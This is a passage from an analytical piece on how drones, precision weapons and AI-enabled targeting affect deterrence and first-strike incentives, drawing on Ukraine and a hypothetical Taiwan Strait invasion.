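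These are expert judgments about the next twenty years, and Mazarr and colleagues say the question is too complex for a definitive answer. They finished their research in September 2020 and did not revise it after Russia invaded Ukraine. They also asked mainly what might make American deterrence fail. A technology that rarely causes wars could still help prevent one. Their conclusion also offers little evidence about compellence.

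The drone example shows when one improvement might be enough and when a combination is needed. Better search alone would raise each drone's chance of success from 10.5 to 14.7 percent and leave about 64 vehicles running, still enough to break through. Protection from jamming alone would raise it to 31.5 percent and leave about 39, too few to break through. One technology can therefore decide a battle if it fixes the most likely cause of failure. But if the attackers needed only 30 vehicles, the defender would have to improve both search and protection from jamming.

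The war at sea supports the case for combining systems, since Ukraine used drone boats together with missiles and aerial reconnaissance. Mazarr and colleagues think the United States could similarly strengthen deterrence by joining drones, precision weapons and AI into networks that threaten any advancing force. They add that the balance between the two sides matters. If both acquire the same systems, neither may gain an advantage that makes its threats more persuasive.

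### Does speed reward striking first?

On land in Ukraine, faster targeting has mostly helped defenders. Attackers have to leave cover and move, which makes them easier to find, while defenders can stay hidden. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be exposed in the same way for hours.

Speed can also help the side that starts a war. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched more than 100 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases and destroyed or damaged bombers on the ground. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) argues that AI shortens the time between a warning and a response, so leaders who fear that delay will be fatal feel more pressure to strike first. She presents this as a danger and does not report that governments have behaved this way. Faster systems could also escalate a crisis by mistake, as in the clash between two swarms that Altmann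 and Sauer imagine.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the defender's weapons can survive the first attack. Suppose again that an attacker needs a 40 percent chance of winning and that the defender's drones would hold that chance to 30 percent. If the defender keeps the drones at a few large bases, a surprise attack might destroy most of them and raise the attacker's chance to 60 percent. The attacker then has a reason to strike early, and a defender that knows this has a reason to launch its drones before it loses them. If the defender hides the same drones in thousands of garages, sheds and fishing harbours, a surprise attack might raise the attacker's chance to only 35 percent, and neither side gains much by going first. The dispersed drones would still need orders and information about targets, so the attacker might attack the communications network instead. Drones that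 can find ships without that network would be harder to disable, but also harder for their commanders to recall.
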